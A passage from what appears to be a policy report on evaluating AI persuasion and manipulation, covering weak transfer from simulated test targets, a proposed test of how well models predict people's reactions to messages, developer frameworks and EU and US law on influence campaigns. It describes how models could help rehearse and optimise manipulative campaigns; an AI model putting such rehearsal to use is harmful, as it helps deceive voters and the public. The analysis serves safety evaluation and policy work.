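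The models were least effective on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. Even a test on real people therefore does not show how well a model will do on a different subject. A test on simulated people has the same limitation, and simulated people may also respond differently from real ones.

### What weak transfer does to the scores

A score against a simulated target can be too high or too low. It is too high if the target gives in more easily than a person would, as ordinary simulated people probably did with the repeating script that Moore and colleagues tried. A laboratory relying on such a target might delay or restrict a harmless model.

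A persuasion test will score a model too low if the simulated target resists something that works on people. Simulated people tend to be unusually good at spotting falsehoods, so a test in which one model tries to talk another into a false claim may miss a persuader that would fool many people. Scoring too low is the more dangerous error because a low score looks like evidence of safety.

The two errors can also occur together and reverse the ranking of two models. Moore and colleagues found that the choice of simulated target changed which leading model looked most persuasive, and that GPT-5's appeals to authority were associated with smaller changes in people's opinions. The second result came from only 32 conversations and was barely significant, but the same pattern appeared in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. Models playing the posters on ChangeMyView, however, seemed to favour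 arguments based on credibility. A model that often cites doctors and professors could therefore do well in a laboratory's simulation but badly with the public.

Simulated targets are still useful for comparing successive versions of one model on one test, as long as the laboratory checks a sample of the results on people. They are a poor basis for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

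None of the tests described here measures how well a model predicts people's responses to messages, which is the ability that matters for rehearsal. A model might refuse to play a con artist, score zero on MakeMePay and still rank deceptive messages accurately, much as GPT-4 could rank anti-vaccine posts. A laboratory could test this ability by having a new model predict the results of completed but unpublished experiments on how messages affect people, then measuring how well its predictions correlate with the results. The test would expose nobody to new manipulation, because the human data would already exist. The laboratory should report refusals separately, so that the provider learns both what the model can do and how often its safeguards stop it.

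### How the companies' frameworks treat manipulation

Leading developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond to them. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

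One critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to rely on the terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than helping someone make a weapon. The disagreement between laboratory tests gives some support to the claim that persuasion is hard to evaluate. But a risk that is hard to measure can still be large, and terms of service help only if the company can find the people who break them.

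OpenAI has since covered manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but says it is still developing an approach for manipulation, and that monitoring after release is often better than testing beforehand.

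The harm from rehearsing an influence campaign depends on who is doing it and why, which is one reason to monitor how models are used. But monitoring has a large gap, because OpenAI also releases open-weight models and cannot observe their use once people have downloaded them. For those models, testing before release is the only chance to learn what they make possible.

The framework's definition of systemic risk also does not fit influence campaigns well. It includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A successful campaign against a vaccine could cause more than 50 deaths, but they would occur over months, and nobody could trace them to one query or even one post.

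Google has what it calls an exploratory threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", with severe harm as the likely result. This wording fits a chatbot that persuades its users. In a rehearsal, the campaign's targets never interact with the model. They see a post or advertisement that someone chose with its help. A model could therefore be excellent at rehearsal and remain below Google's threshold. Google also does not monitor the machines on which its open Gemma model ran the simulated campaigns in IO Factory.

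Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, because it expects that harm from manipulation will develop slowly and that society will be able to defend itself. Slow harm gives people time to respond only if someone notices the campaign.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for persuasion. It covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and research on social impacts. Anthropic does assess harmful manipulation under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic now each cover manipulation mainly in a document written for regulators.

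### Which rules reach the testing stage

Usage policies are the most direct control on rehearsal, because they apply to anything a customer does with the model, even if the results are never published. OpenAI's limits on political campaigning would cover a party that tests its slogans on simulated voters, as well as one that has the model write them. Anthropic bars influence operations, and ConductAtlas notes that the company may review users' inputs and can slow, suspend or close an account. But these policies are contract terms, so they bind only customers, and enforcing them requires the kind of detection that the base-rate example shows is difficult.

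Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A rehearsal on its own probably falls outside the ban, because it doesn't change any real person's behaviour. The ban may cover a single system that writes messages, tests them on simulated agents and then posts those that perform best. Because the ban applies to systems that aim to distort behaviour as well as those that have this effect, a regulator could argue that the testing is part of a prohibited system. That argument is weaker if a person chooses the message and posts it by hand.

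The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings extra duties. It makes an exception for systems whose output does not directly reach voters, such as tools that organise or optimise campaigns from an administrative or logistical point of view. Vendors of synthetic voters will presumably rely on this exception, because only campaign staff see the simulated answers. But choosing the most persuasive message is not really a logistical task, and if the tool also writes the advertisement, voters do see its output. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

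The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies at an earlier point, placing duties on model providers rather than on the campaigns that use their models. Companies that sign the voluntary code agree to assess their most capable models for several systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, as Dementaviciute and colleagues note. But a provider could conclude that a model is a mediocre persuader without testing how well it predicts people's reactions. The code would be more useful against rehearsal if regulators interpreted "manipulation" to include that ability.

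Election law mostly concerns publication and money. Rules that require labels on advertisements or ban deceptive deepfakes take effect when a campaign shows something to voters, so they don't cover drafts it tests and rejects. A subscription to a simulation service may still appear in public records, because federal candidates in the United States must itemise payments of more than $200 to a supplier and state their purpose. However, a campaign that buys the service through a consultant may list only the consultant. American law also bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence elections, so a foreign operator who pays for message tests could arguably break it before posting anything.

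The EU's regulation on political advertising may go further, because it defines political advertising to include the "preparation" of a message as well as its publication. Companies that provide political advertising services must keep records of what they did and for whom. A vendor that tests advertisements for a party might therefore have to record that work, but it is unclear whether the duty covers a draft that never runs.

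Data protection law can apply to the simulated audience. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to information about a person's political opinions, and using it normally requires explicit consent or another narrow legal ground. A party that builds digital twins of real voters from surveys or social media is processing that information as soon as it creates them, before it sends any message. This requirement doesn't apply if the party invents personas, each with an age, a job and a party preference, because it uses nobody's data.
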